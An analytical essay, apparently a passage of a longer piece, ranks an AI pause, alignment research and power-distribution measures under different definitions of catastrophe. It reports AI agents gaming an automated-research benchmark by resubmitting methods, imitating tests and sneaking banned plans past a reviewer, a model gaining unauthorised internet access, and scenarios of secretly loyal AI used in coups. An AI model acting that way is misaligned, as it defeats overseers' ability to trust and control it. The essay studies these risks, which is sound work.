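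A long pause could be worth more than it seems, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose there are five such problems, each with a 50% chance of being solved in time without a pause, and each decade of pause halves each problem's chance of going unsolved. The chance of solving all five is then 3% with no pause, 24% after one decade and 51% after two. The second decade adds more than the first, even though it improves the odds on each problem by less. If only one problem mattered, the first decade would add twice as much as the second.

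According to the essay, we can't count on superintelligent AI to solve these problems itself, because an aligned system must either have fixed values, which would make any moral mistakes in them permanent, or let its operators change its goals, in which case the first people to control it could use it to take over the world. A commenter replies that what remains is an ordinary power struggle, since a system aligned with a decent person would deal with every other problem as that person wished. The response is that power-hungry people tend to win power struggles. This seems right, and it is a reason to fear what alignment research might lead to if nobody also limits who controls the results.

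The essay expresses less confidence that a pause is achievable. It concedes that advocating one might not be the most cost-effective choice, and that if AI-enabled totalitarianism were the only problem left, working on it directly might be better. The second point matters here because lock-in is the only post-alignment danger the example includes as a separate outcome. The argument that a pause helps with everything is strongest when there are many dangers, and the example has few.

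One objection to the essay is that somebody has to enforce the pause. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made this objection to Amodei's second essay. Le Pogam complained that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off. He also expects the biggest companies to write the rules and shut newcomers out. OpenAI makes a related point, crediting commercial competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power. Another worry is that the careful developers will stop and the least scrupulous one will get ahead. Amodei has authoritarian governments in mind, but a reckless company would raise the same problem.

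The two worries apply to different pauses. A halt by one company lets rivals catch up but gives officials no new powers. A worldwide moratorium that held would leave nobody ahead, but inspectors would need the authority to search data centres and shut them down, and whoever commanded the inspectors might keep that authority permanently. A coordinated slowdown among a few countries has some of both problems. So probably no single sign in the lock-in column is correct for every kind of pause, but even reversing the sign would not change the ranking on the extinction definition, which ignores lock-in.

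### Human extinction and total extinction

"Extinction" can mean human extinction, where no humans are left, or total extinction, where no intelligent life originating on Earth is left. Descendants of humans normally count as survivors under the first definition, even if they have changed themselves beyond recognition. Total extinction also requires that no AI civilisation survives. Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk covers all intelligent life originating on Earth, not only humans.

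The difference is large for AI because a misaligned system could kill everyone and then build a civilisation of its own, leaving humanity extinct but not intelligent life. In the example, a pause and alignment research reduce extinction by preventing this kind of takeover, so on the second reading they don't reduce it at all. Power-distribution measures still add their point of extinction risk, because it comes from biological weapons, and a pandemic that killed everyone before AI could maintain itself would leave no successor.

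| Reading | Pause | Alignment research | Power-distribution measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Total extinction | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Someone certain of the second reading has no reason to fund a pause or alignment research rather than keep the money. Now let $p_1$ be the credence in total extinction as the only catastrophe, $p_2$ the credence in the disempowerment definition and $p_3$ the credence in the curtailed-potential definition. The scores on those two definitions are 3 and 1 for a pause and 4 and 2 for alignment research, which gives

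$$EC(\text{alignment}) - EC(\text{pause}) = 0 \cdot p_1 + (4-3)\,p_2 + (2-1)\,p_3 = p_2 + p_3$$

Alignment research therefore ranks above a pause if we give any credence to either of the other two definitions. With 98% credence in total extinction and 1% in each of the others, it leads by only 0.02 points.

Suppose a funder has 60% credence in the extinction definition, all of it on human extinction, and 20% in each of the other two definitions. The pause then leads 2.0 to 1.8. If the funder moves half of that 60% to total extinction, alignment research leads 1.5 to 1.4, even though their credence in the extinction definition is still 60%.

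The zeros are approximate, because an AI system might kill everyone and then break down, leaving nothing behind. If this happened in a tenth of the cases that the interventions prevent, a pause would score 0.2 on total extinction and alignment research 0.1. The pause would then rank above alignment research only for a funder with more than 91% credence that total extinction is the only catastrophe.

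## If catastrophe means permanent disempowerment: the case for putting alignment research first

In the example, a funder who is certain that catastrophe means permanent disempowerment ranks alignment research first, with a score of 4, compared with 3 for a pause and −1 for power-distribution measures. On this definition, alignment research gets full credit for reducing the risk of losing control by 3 points.

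### Why losing control might be as bad as dying out

Life under AI control could be comfortable. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe an economy that grows quickly and supports people through dividends or a basic income, while nearly all of its activity goes into building computers and running calculations for purposes unrelated to people. They consider this an enormous loss even if nobody lives worse than today, because humanity could no longer use resources for ends it had chosen.

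Nobody could reverse the loss, either. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments and ideologies, even those that did appalling things, have always needed people to keep them running. That left people with some influence, which eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. A system that can run without people has no such limit. Kulveit and colleagues compare humans in the worst case to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

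The risk that AI rulers eventually let humanity die out is a risk of extinction, so it should be included in the probabilities. If a share $s$ of the futures in which AI takes permanent control eventually end with everyone dead, then on the extinction definition a pause scores $2 + s$ and alignment research scores $1 + 3s$. Alignment research therefore comes first when $s$ is above one half. A funder who expects AI rulers to let humanity die out can favour alignment research without caring about control for its own sake.

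The disempowerment definition rests on a stronger claim, that having no say would be terrible even if people were always fed. This is harder to defend than it looks, because the subjects of a permanent dictator have no say either, and the definition doesn't count their situation as a catastrophe. Anyone who accepts the definition has to value humanity's control over the future more than each person's share in that control. Under a dictator, the future still follows some human being's wishes, however narrow, while under AI control it might follow nobody's. This view is consistent, but it gives surprisingly little weight to the billions of people under the dictator.

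### Why alignment research reduces both risks

The same fault can lead to extinction or to loss of control. An AI system that pursues an aim nobody gave it, and that can resist correction, might kill people because they are in its way, or it might leave them alive and stop taking orders. The outcome depends on details of the aim that nobody can predict, but researchers can prevent the fault without knowing which outcome it would have caused.

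A pause also reduces both risks, by 2 points and 1 point. Alignment research ranks first only because it has a larger effect on loss of control, at 3 points. If that effect were less than 2 points, the pause would rank first on this definition too.

### What automated researchers can fix

Some of the most detailed recent evidence comes from AI systems that do alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had them try to fix ten known faults in small models with public weights. The faults included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful).

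Five agents worked on each fault in parallel, for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, received a score and tried again. It could also build on whatever the other four had posted to a shared forum. The score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closed:

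$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{baseline}}$$

Raising a model's honesty score from 40% to 70%, for instance, closes half the gap. The agents had to improve scores on all of three to five benchmarks (standardised tests), because the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which drops to zero if any score fails to improve. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. The researchers rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

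For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers, according to Anthropic. But deception was a favourable case, and the agents closed less than 30% of the gap on sycophancy in runs that the researchers used to test parts of their set-up.

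The comparison with people isn't fair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each of the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing the results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Starting the agents with a human idea didn't improve their results.

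In the test closest to real practice, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This took about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, so the 65% may overstate how well the model behaves.

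Two other projects give similar evidence. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presents an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and jailbreaks with little human help. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that its agents outperformed people at training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The second task is more relevant here, because people will be the weaker supervisors if AI becomes more capable than they are.

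### Rule-breaking, and the distance to permanent disempowerment

Released models still exceed the limits people set for them, and some of the evidence comes from the same experiment. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten it built training data that imitated the test, and in eight it tried to get a banned plan past the reviewer that had to approve it. Some attempts combined these. The OpenAI model that gained unauthorised access to the internet in September exceeded its limits by much more, but it was an internal model, not a released one.

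A funder can infer little from this evidence about the probability of permanent disempowerment. To estimate that probability from a cheating rate, they would need to know how often AI systems overstep when nobody is watching and far more is at stake, whether the systems could keep what they gained, and whether people could ever take it back. The cheating agents stood to gain a better place on a leaderboard, and the researchers excluded the attempts they caught. Someone could have expected these results whether they put the risk of permanent AI control at 1% or 40%.

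The improvements are just as hard to convert into a probability. Closing 85% of the gap on a deception test doesn't prevent 85% of takeovers, or any other known share of them. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also point out that new or rare failures have no benchmarks for the agents to work on. An earlier version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the change from "reliably" to "well-characterized" sensibly weakened the claim. A takeover would need to succeed only once, and it might well come from a failure nobody had characterised.

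Companies have their own reasons to fix a model that flatters its users, leaks private data or obeys instructions hidden in a web page, because it is a bad product, and at $4 an hour they can afford to pay for the fixes. A grant would probably add more on problems without a benchmark, though there is much less evidence that anyone can make progress on those.

Automated research on those problems could even do harm. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about research that looks convincing but contains a critical error that neither people nor agents notice, which would leave developers confident that a dangerous system was safe. They set aside cases where AI agents sabotage the research, or where everyone knows the agents have found no solution.

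Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Say that a block of alignment research lowers the combined risk of extinction and lost control by 6 points if it is sound, and raises it by 4 if it contains such an error, because a developer goes ahead with a system it would otherwise have held back. With a 20% chance of error, the expected reduction is

$$0.8 \times 6 - 0.2 \times 4 = 4$$

which is the score in the example. With a 30% chance it falls to 3, level with a pause.

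### Who commands an obedient AI

*The Alignment Trap* raises a different objection, which applies even if the research succeeds. Techniques that make AI obey also make it more useful to whoever gives the orders. The essay adds that controllable AI is easier to sell, so alignment research attracts investment and speeds up development. It suggests that researchers should consider keeping their safety techniques private, as many already want to do with capabilities research.

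Several readers replied that the power would still exist without the techniques. One pointed out that most of the essay's argument works equally well with a misaligned AI in the dictator's place, since such a system could coordinate with its own copies and would not need loyal soldiers. If nobody could control the AI, it would consolidate power for itself. Another reader doubted that secrecy would slow anything down and expected it to leave developers building AI that nobody could control.

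These replies are convincing on the disempowerment definition but may not satisfy anyone who rejects it. A technique that turned every AI takeover into a dictatorship by the AI's owner would cut the probability of loss of control from 15% to zero and raise the probability of lock-in from 20% to 35%. It would score 15 on the disempowerment definition, almost four times as much as alignment research, but 0 on the curtailed-potential definition. A funder who finds that score of 15 absurd doesn't really hold the disempowerment definition.

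The point about speed is different, because faster development could raise the risk of losing control to AI. One reader answered that at least one company will go as fast as it can anyway. That answer is weaker since the pauses of 2026, when Anthropic delayed training a model partly to improve its alignment. It would have had less reason to wait if it had already had the techniques it wanted. Shorter delays may therefore offset some of the gains from alignment research, and the score of 4 doesn't account for this.

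Another reply to the essay argues that kinds of safety research also differ in how much they would help a would-be ruler. The faults that Chen and colleagues studied illustrate this. An AI that ignores instructions hidden in the documents it reads would help a ruler, because his opponents could not use such instructions to turn it against him. An honest AI would give him accurate reports, but it might also answer an inspector truthfully. Training a model to refuse harmful requests would hinder him, at least until he obtained the weights and trained the refusals out. A funder who gives some credence to the curtailed-potential definition can therefore choose among alignment projects on this basis, or pair them with safeguards against coups.

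### Losing influence while every system obeys

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without a dictator or a disobedient AI. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them, by voting or deciding what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human work. They think this dependence on human work matters more than most of us realise, since nobody has seen a society without it.

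In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of GDP, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Firms produce what people want because people can pay for it, and most people earn that money by doing work firms need. If AI does the work more cheaply, the money goes elsewhere. A company that has humans check its decisions is slower than its rivals and loses business to them, so even managers who dislike the trend have to follow it.

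Governments would change for similar reasons. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less to lose by neglecting its citizens, as some oil states do today, and an automated police force will not refuse an order. Culture would also lose a safeguard. In the past, an ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them, but AI systems could sustain such an ideology without human followers.

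Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on governments to rein in the economy, or on voters to rein in governments, can simply move the problem. If the state pays everyone an income to replace lost wages, people depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. Companies can also spend some of their profits from automation on lobbying and winning over the public.

In this scenario, people lose influence because of what companies and ministries have reason to ask of AI systems, even if every system does exactly as it is told. One system buys what a company wants, and another drafts the law a ministry asked for. "Gradual Disempowerment" therefore argues that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the gradual loss of influence.

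Critics of the argument ask why people with obedient AI would let this happen, since shareholders would still own the companies and anyone could ask a truthful AI adviser where events were heading and what to do. If people lost control anyway, the critics suspect that either the AI was misaligned or a few humans had taken power. Defenders reply that an AI that serves a ministry doesn't necessarily serve the citizens, and that leaders already often ignore good advice. Truthful advice may also fail to stop a race if each competitor would lose too much by leaving it alone.

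Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the scenario on sociological grounds. In his view, it includes the feedback that makes matters worse but omits the feedback that would limit the damage, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People react to what they expect from a technology, often before it arrives, and he thinks fear of advanced AI could set off major social conflict. This is a good reason to doubt that the slide is inevitable, but weaker evidence that resistance would succeed, because Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments predict and suppress unrest before it can put any real pressure on them.

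The argument matters for the score because the example's 15% risk of losing control covers both takeovers and gradual loss. Cutting it by 3 points means removing a fifth of the whole. Suppose instead that alignment research removes a fifth of the takeover risk and does nothing about gradual loss, which makes up a share $g$ of the 15%. Its score on the disempowerment definition becomes

$$1 + 3(1 - g) = 4 - 3g$$

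A pause keeps its score of 3, since slower progress also slows the handover of decisions. Alignment research then ranks first only if $g$, the gradual share of the risk, is below one third. If $g$ is one half, alignment research scores 2.5 and the pause scores higher. Alignment research could still score 4 if it were more effective against takeovers, but at that value of $g$ it would have to remove 40% of the takeover risk.

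Alignment research might also directly increase or reduce gradual loss. As the critics say, truthful advisers would help people notice the loss. But people hand over decisions more readily to systems they trust, and one additional point of gradual loss would cancel alignment research's lead over a pause. On balance, the figure of 4 looks somewhat too high for research that only makes individual systems obey, and a funder who takes the gradual route seriously should regard alignment research and a pause as close to tied.

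Other technical work might do more to prevent gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much of the economy AI controls, building AI delegates that represent people's interests, and studying how societies of humans and machines can stay responsive to human wishes. They also want stronger democratic processes and limits on what AI may own or decide, which look more like power-distribution measures than alignment research. The example assumes that power-distribution measures have no effect on the risk of losing control. To rank above a pause under this definition of catastrophe, they would have to lower that risk by more than 4 points.

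## If catastrophe means curtailed potential: the case for putting power distribution first

In the example, a funder who is certain of the curtailed-potential definition ranks power-distribution measures first with a score of 3, followed by alignment research with 2 and a pause with 1. The scores are based on the assumption that permanent rule by a few people would be a total loss. Many people who fear such rule would say that it would ruin much of the future but not all of it, in which case the ranking depends on how much would be ruined.

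### Why avoiding catastrophe may not be enough

Bostrom proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb that anyone who wants to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against it in *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought. A treaty that divides up space, or a law on the rights of digital minds, could make the whole future somewhat better or worse without bringing anyone near a catastrophe, and Maxipok ignores such effects.

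MacAskill and Assadi split an action's impact into two parts. Let $P$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and $K$ the expected value of the future if people do avoid it, on a scale where catastrophe is worth 0. Write $x$ for the action and $b$ for a baseline in which the funder wastes the money. The gain from the action is then

$$\Delta EV_x = (P_x - P_b)\,K_b + P_x\,(K_x - K_b)$$

The term containing $P_x - P_b$ is the existential impact, which comes from making catastrophe more or less likely. The term containing $K_x - K_b$ is the trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe happens.

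The two can pull in opposite directions. In a case that MacAskill and Assadi call Strong World Government, small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. If the future without this government is worth 1, the calculation is short:

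| Choice | Chance of survival | Value if people survive | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world government | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| World government | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The government has an existential impact of +0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05. It is the right choice under Maxipok, even though it makes the future worse in expectation. It would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

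Something similar happens in the running example if rule by a few loses half of the future's value and the funder doesn't consider that loss drastic enough to count as a catastrophe. Power-distribution measures then lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 75% to 74%, because they add a point of extinction risk. Their existential impact is about −0.87 percentage points. But they also make rule by a few less likely, which gives them a trajectory impact of about +1.87 points. Overall, they raise the expected value of the future by 1 point, but a follower of Maxipok would refuse to fund them even if the money had no other use.

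### Whether futures are all or nothing

Maxipok would be good advice if almost every likely future were either close to the best possible or nearly worthless. The only way to do much good would then be to make the nearly worthless futures less likely. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy, and they examine three arguments for it.

Bostrom has suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would approach the best course over time. One reason to expect this is that people with enormous wealth gain little for themselves from having more, so even a weak wish to do good could determine how they spend nearly all of it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish wants, such as wanting to live as long as possible, have no natural limit, and that a wish to do good can be badly misguided. For example, people might use the stars to build endless temples to their favourite god. A permanent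 dictator is an especially hard case for the argument, because he could learn what is good and not care, or make sure he never learned it.

Perhaps value has an upper limit instead. A hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people on an unspoiled Earth already seems very good, and hardly anyone would accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for a small chance of something better. If the limit is low enough, most futures in which people survive come close to it. But badness has no matching limit. Ten times as many beings in agony seems about ten times as bad, so futures could still differ enormously in how terrible they are. There are roughly $10^{22}$ star systems within reach, and MacAskill and Assadi calculate that humanity's survival would be bad in expectation if the very worst future had more than about a one in $10^{22}$ chance of happening, so people who favour Maxipok would not want to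 defend it on those grounds.

The best use of resources might also be so much better than any other that only futures devoted to it matter. Evidence from human experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next. But perceived brightness and loudness grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and if pleasure works the same way, the best experiences may not be so extreme. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided, but they point out that even if the claim is true, different groups could divide the resources. If a tenth of the resources went to people who used them in the best way, the future would have at least a tenth of its possible value, and any other fraction is possible too.

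Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. Someone who is half convinced by it, and otherwise expects futures of every quality, should expect a fair spread overall. This might not hold if the best futures would be far better were Dichotomy true, but checking that requires comparing value across moral theories, and according to the paper, nobody agrees on how to do so.

A reader objected to the argument about sharing that if a vast number of groups divide the resources, the good and bad groups will average out and the total value will be very hard to change. Surviving until the division would then matter most. This is a good objection to trying to slightly improve one group's values. It is a much weaker objection to power-distribution measures, which are meant to stop one group from taking everything before any division happens.

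### Whether lesser losses last

Perhaps only extinction makes a lasting difference, since wars and dictatorships have always ended. According to MacAskill and Assadi, that would justify maximising the chance that civilisation of human origin survives, rather than Maxipok. They argue that this goal wouldn't favour alignment research, because AI systems that killed everyone could carry on a civilisation of their own.

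They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. An AI system that enforces a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and compare itself with the original to check that its aims hadn't changed. If people settle space, star systems may be much easier to defend than to conquer, so whoever arrived first might keep them. Temporary power could also become permanent. A dictator secure for ten years could use them to win another twenty, and by then have AI capable of keeping him in power indefinitely.

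Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, discussed the historical comparison with Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview recorded in December 2025. Rival powers conquered Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union lost out to competitors that had different systems. A regime that ruled the whole world would have no rivals to conquer or outcompete it. Even if several powers remained, they might use AI to enforce a permanent division of territory, although Hadshar says it isn't clear that the technology will allow this.

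One reader of the Forethought paper doubted that AI could keep a regime in power permanently, because new evidence might change what the AI's concepts mean, and so change its aims, and because an AI that sometimes acted at random might eventually let people escape. This could be right over very long periods. Since a regime that eventually falls doesn't count as locked in, such doubts are a reason to lower the example's 20% baseline for lock-in, and probably the 4 points that power-distribution measures remove from it, but not the estimate of how bad permanent rule would be.

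### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

MacAskill and Assadi criticise a precise version of Maxipok, which holds that in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long term, any action that is nearly the best overall must also be nearly the best on existential impact. Another reader objected that Bostrom had offered only a rule of thumb, which should be judged by how often it works compared with the alternatives. On this view, finding a few better actions doesn't refute the rule, because people would need practical guidance for finding such actions regularly.

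Maxipok may also be easier to agree on. One reply pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might promise not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. A reader of the short summary *Against Maxipok* objected, however, that Maxipok relies on people knowing how to reduce existential risk, yet they can't settle whether to slow AI down or press on and try to solve alignment before someone less careful builds a dangerous system.

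The reply about rules of thumb is fair, but a funder who scores each option doesn't need one, because partial losses can be included in the scores. The worry about agreement also applies less to power-distribution measures than to plans to choose the right values for the future. Two governments can agree that no one person should command an army of machines even if they have different ideas of the good life.

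### How a few people could take power

The most detailed account of the danger is *AI-enabled coups*, an April 2025 report for Forethought by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar. It considers AI systems far more capable than those available at the time, which would surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. It describes three ways such systems would make coups easier, even in established democracies.

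AI systems could be openly loyal to whoever leads an institution. Dictators today depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who may refuse orders they find abhorrent. In one of the report's scenarios, an army facing a powerful rival rushes to replace its soldiers with robots. It trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first, so the robots sometimes obey illegal orders.

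A chief executive whose engineers are mostly AI systems could also have them make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, and an army could eventually buy systems that had passed every test but would side with him in a coup. The report notes that models had already learned to hide their aims in experiments, though only in ways that were easy to detect.

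Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest systems. If AI becomes as efficient as the human brain, a large company could perhaps run millions or billions of copies by 2030. An executive or official with sole access to this workforce could use it to design weapons, break into military networks, find weaknesses in a constitution or create secret loyalties that nobody else could detect.

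The dangers grow if a single project does all frontier development. No outsider would know enough to audit its systems, and no rival systems would be capable enough to monitor them. A pause that required merging frontier projects into one would carry this risk.

A small group might take power without a coup. In a scenario Hadshar described to Qureshi, the United States still holds elections, but parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by technology companies. Nobody has a job, so voters pick whoever offers the most generous handouts. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and much of what people believe. The public loses its leverage much as it does in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but here that power goes to particular people.

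### Safeguards against coups

*AI-enabled coups* recommends rules for the legitimate use of AI. Companies could include them in the documents that set out how a model should behave, and in their contracts with governments. AI systems would follow the law and refuse to help anyone bypass a company's security or insert a secret loyalty. No single official would command enough military AI to stage a coup. Armed forces would buy from several suppliers that rely on different AI projects, so that one compromised model could not corrupt every weapon.

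Such rules are difficult to write. In a constitutional crisis, authorities may disagree about what the law requires, and an AI system may know too little about recent events to judge between them. Strict rules would also slow legitimate work, giving an ambitious leader a respectable excuse to remove the rules.

Audits would look for secret loyalties in models that appear to follow the rules. The report cites an experiment in which four teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. The three teams that could examine its training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. Auditors who can only query a model could easily miss a loyalty that its makers tried to hide, so they will need to see the training data, and preferably the training code and its history too.

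Information security would make secret loyalties harder to insert and would keep people from using versions of a model that refuse nothing. The measures must work against even a company's most senior executives, who can simply demand access. The report suggests that separate teams write the rules for a model, turn them into training data and train the model. Several people would review all the code. The company would also compute a digital fingerprint of the finished model and store it in several places, so that anyone could later check for tampering.

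Sharing access to AI prevents one group from having its powers alone, but it creates the risk of misuse. A capability that only one person controls could help him seize power, and one that everybody has could reach terrorists or hostile states. The report therefore recommends different treatment for different capabilities:

| Capability | Who should have it |
|---|---|
| Strategy and planning | Usually the public, and otherwise many groups, including all political parties |
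| AI research | Company employees and outside auditors |
| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, then a wider group |
| Weapons development | Few people, overseen by several government bodies |

The extra point of extinction risk in the example comes from this sharing. A programme that followed the table would probably add less risk than one that released every model to everyone, since only vetted people would have access to the most dangerous abilities. It would still add some risk, because more people with access could leak a model or have it stolen, and nobody can be sure in advance which abilities will turn out to be dangerous.

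A leader who wanted power badly enough could remove many of these safeguards. The report responds that changing some of them, such as the terms on which a company sells AI to a government, would require others' consent. It also predicts that many would-be rulers would be opportunists, who would take power if it were easy but wouldn't spend years dismantling protections to get it. That seems plausible of executives who have never thought about a coup, but less so of a head of state who is already working around the courts.

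Hadshar also worries that some safeguards merely move power from one group to another. She told Qureshi that a well-meaning company might secretly build an off switch into its systems in case a government used them to seize power. Audits that found the switch would remove a check on that government. Requiring several branches of government and outside bodies to share the oversight should help, but a grant that protected only against companies, or only against officials, might reduce lock-in by far less than the 4 points in the example.

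### Human rulers and AI rulers

The case for power distribution also depends on how human rule compares with AI rule. Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad, for other reasons as well as sadism. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish, whereas developers reward models for being kind and honest. A human ruler might also make huge mistakes that a very capable AI would avoid, although a ruler who listened to AI advice could avoid them too.

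Davidson acknowledges serious points on the other side. An AI that had seized power would not be typical, because its training must have failed in at least one important way. Future models may also learn mostly from automated tasks that reward success instead of kindness. But a person who seized power wouldn't be typical either, and would be more likely than most to be ruthless and self-obsessed.

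One reader who replied to Davidson argued that AI takeover is much more likely than a human dictatorship to end in extinction, because almost nobody wants to kill all humans, but an AI with unpredictable aims might do so while pursuing them. The same reader thought that life under a dictator could still improve one day, whereas extinction is final. Another answered that past dictators had to treat some people well because they needed those people's help. A dictator who could replace everyone with machines might kill more than 95% of humanity, and the survivors might have so little power that the result would be morally close to extinction.

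In the example, the points about extinction and recovery don't make AI control any worse than human rule, because futures in which AI kills everyone already appear in the extinction column, and the lock-in column includes only regimes that nobody can undo. That leaves a comparison between two permanent regimes under which people survive. There is very little evidence about which is worse, since Davidson had to extrapolate from the models of early 2025, and no human has ever held unlimited power over the world.

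### How bad rule by a few has to be

Let $s$ be the share of the future's value that rule by a few would destroy, so that $s = 1$ means it is as bad as extinction. As in the earlier calculation, where $w$ stood for this share, the scores on the curtailed-potential definition are

$$\text{pause} = 3 - 2s, \qquad \text{alignment} = 4 - 2s, \qquad \text{power distribution} = 4s - 1$$

Power distribution therefore ranks first only when $s$ is above 5/6, or about 83%.

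| Share of value lost, $s$ | Pause | Alignment research | Power-distribution measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

At $s = 0.5$, power distribution ranks last. It overtakes a pause when $s$ reaches two-thirds and alignment research at five-sixths. Below one-quarter, power-distribution measures do more harm than good, because the extinction risk they add outweighs their benefits. So a funder can believe that a permanent dictatorship would destroy half of all future value, a catastrophe by almost anyone's standards, and still have reason to fund either of the other two first.

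The share $s$ compares rule by a few with an open future, not a perfect one. Suppose an open future would achieve 20% of the best possible value because free people would still waste most of their opportunities. If a dictatorship would achieve 5%, then $s$ is 0.75 and alignment research ranks first. If it would achieve only 2%, then $s$ is 0.9 and power distribution ranks first. A funder who is pessimistic about free societies therefore has less reason to protect them, unless they are equally pessimistic about dictators.

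There are good reasons to expect a large loss. The struggle for power favours ruthless people, and once it is over, nobody can change the winner's mind through public debate. Where there are many groups, they can also trade, so that each gets more of what it cares about most, whereas a sole ruler has nobody to trade with. But a takeover that relied on AI might reward technical foresight more than cruelty. Public debate might also deteriorate in free societies if AI becomes good enough at persuasion. These doubts make it hard to insist on a figure above 83%, though a higher figure could still be reasonable.

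If the ruler kept huge numbers of people alive to suffer, the regime would be worse than extinction, so $s$ would exceed 1 and power distribution's lead over alignment research, $6s - 5$, would keep growing. At $s = 1.5$, a pause has no net value because the lock-in it adds cancels out the deaths and lost control it prevents. Above $s = 2$, even alignment research does more harm than good.

A funder who is unsure about $s$ can use its expected value, since each score changes in proportion to it. Suppose rule by a few would most likely destroy 60% of the future's value, but has a 10% chance of being three times as bad as extinction. The expected value of $s$ is

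$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 3 = 0.84$$

which is just enough to put power distribution first. With a 5% chance of the terrible regime, it falls to 0.72, and alignment research leads by 2.56 to 1.88. The ranking may therefore depend on a small probability of extreme cruelty that nobody knows how to estimate.

All these figures assume that permanent AI control is as bad as extinction. If it destroys only a share $c$ of the future's value, a pause scores $2 + c - 2s$ and alignment research $1 + 3c - 2s$, while power-distribution measures still score $4s - 1$. If human and AI rule are equally bad ($c = s$), power distribution ranks first when each would destroy more than two-thirds of the future's value. If Davidson is right that AI rule would be less bad, the threshold for human rule is lower. With $s = 0.75$ and $c = 0.6$, for instance, power distribution scores 2, alignment research 1.3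 and a pause 1.1.

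## The combined ranking, and how far credences must move to change it

Suppose a funder has a credence of 0.3 in the extinction definition, 0.3 in the disempowerment definition and 0.4 in the curtailed-potential definition. Alignment research then ranks first on the equal-stakes scale, given the effects originally assumed in the example. Each cell below is a credence multiplied by a score.

| Intervention | Extinction | Disempowerment | Curtailed potential | Total |
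|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Alignment research | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Power-distribution measures | 0.3 × (−1) = −0.3 | 0.3 × (−1) = −0.3 | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 | 0.6 |

Power distribution ranks last overall, although it ranks first on the curtailed-potential definition, which the funder finds the most credible of the three. On that definition, it scores only 1 point more than alignment research, which ranks second. It scores 2 points less than alignment research on the extinction definition and 5 points less on the disempowerment definition. Weighted by the credences, these differences are +0.4, −0.6 and −1.5, so alignment research finishes 1.7 points ahead.

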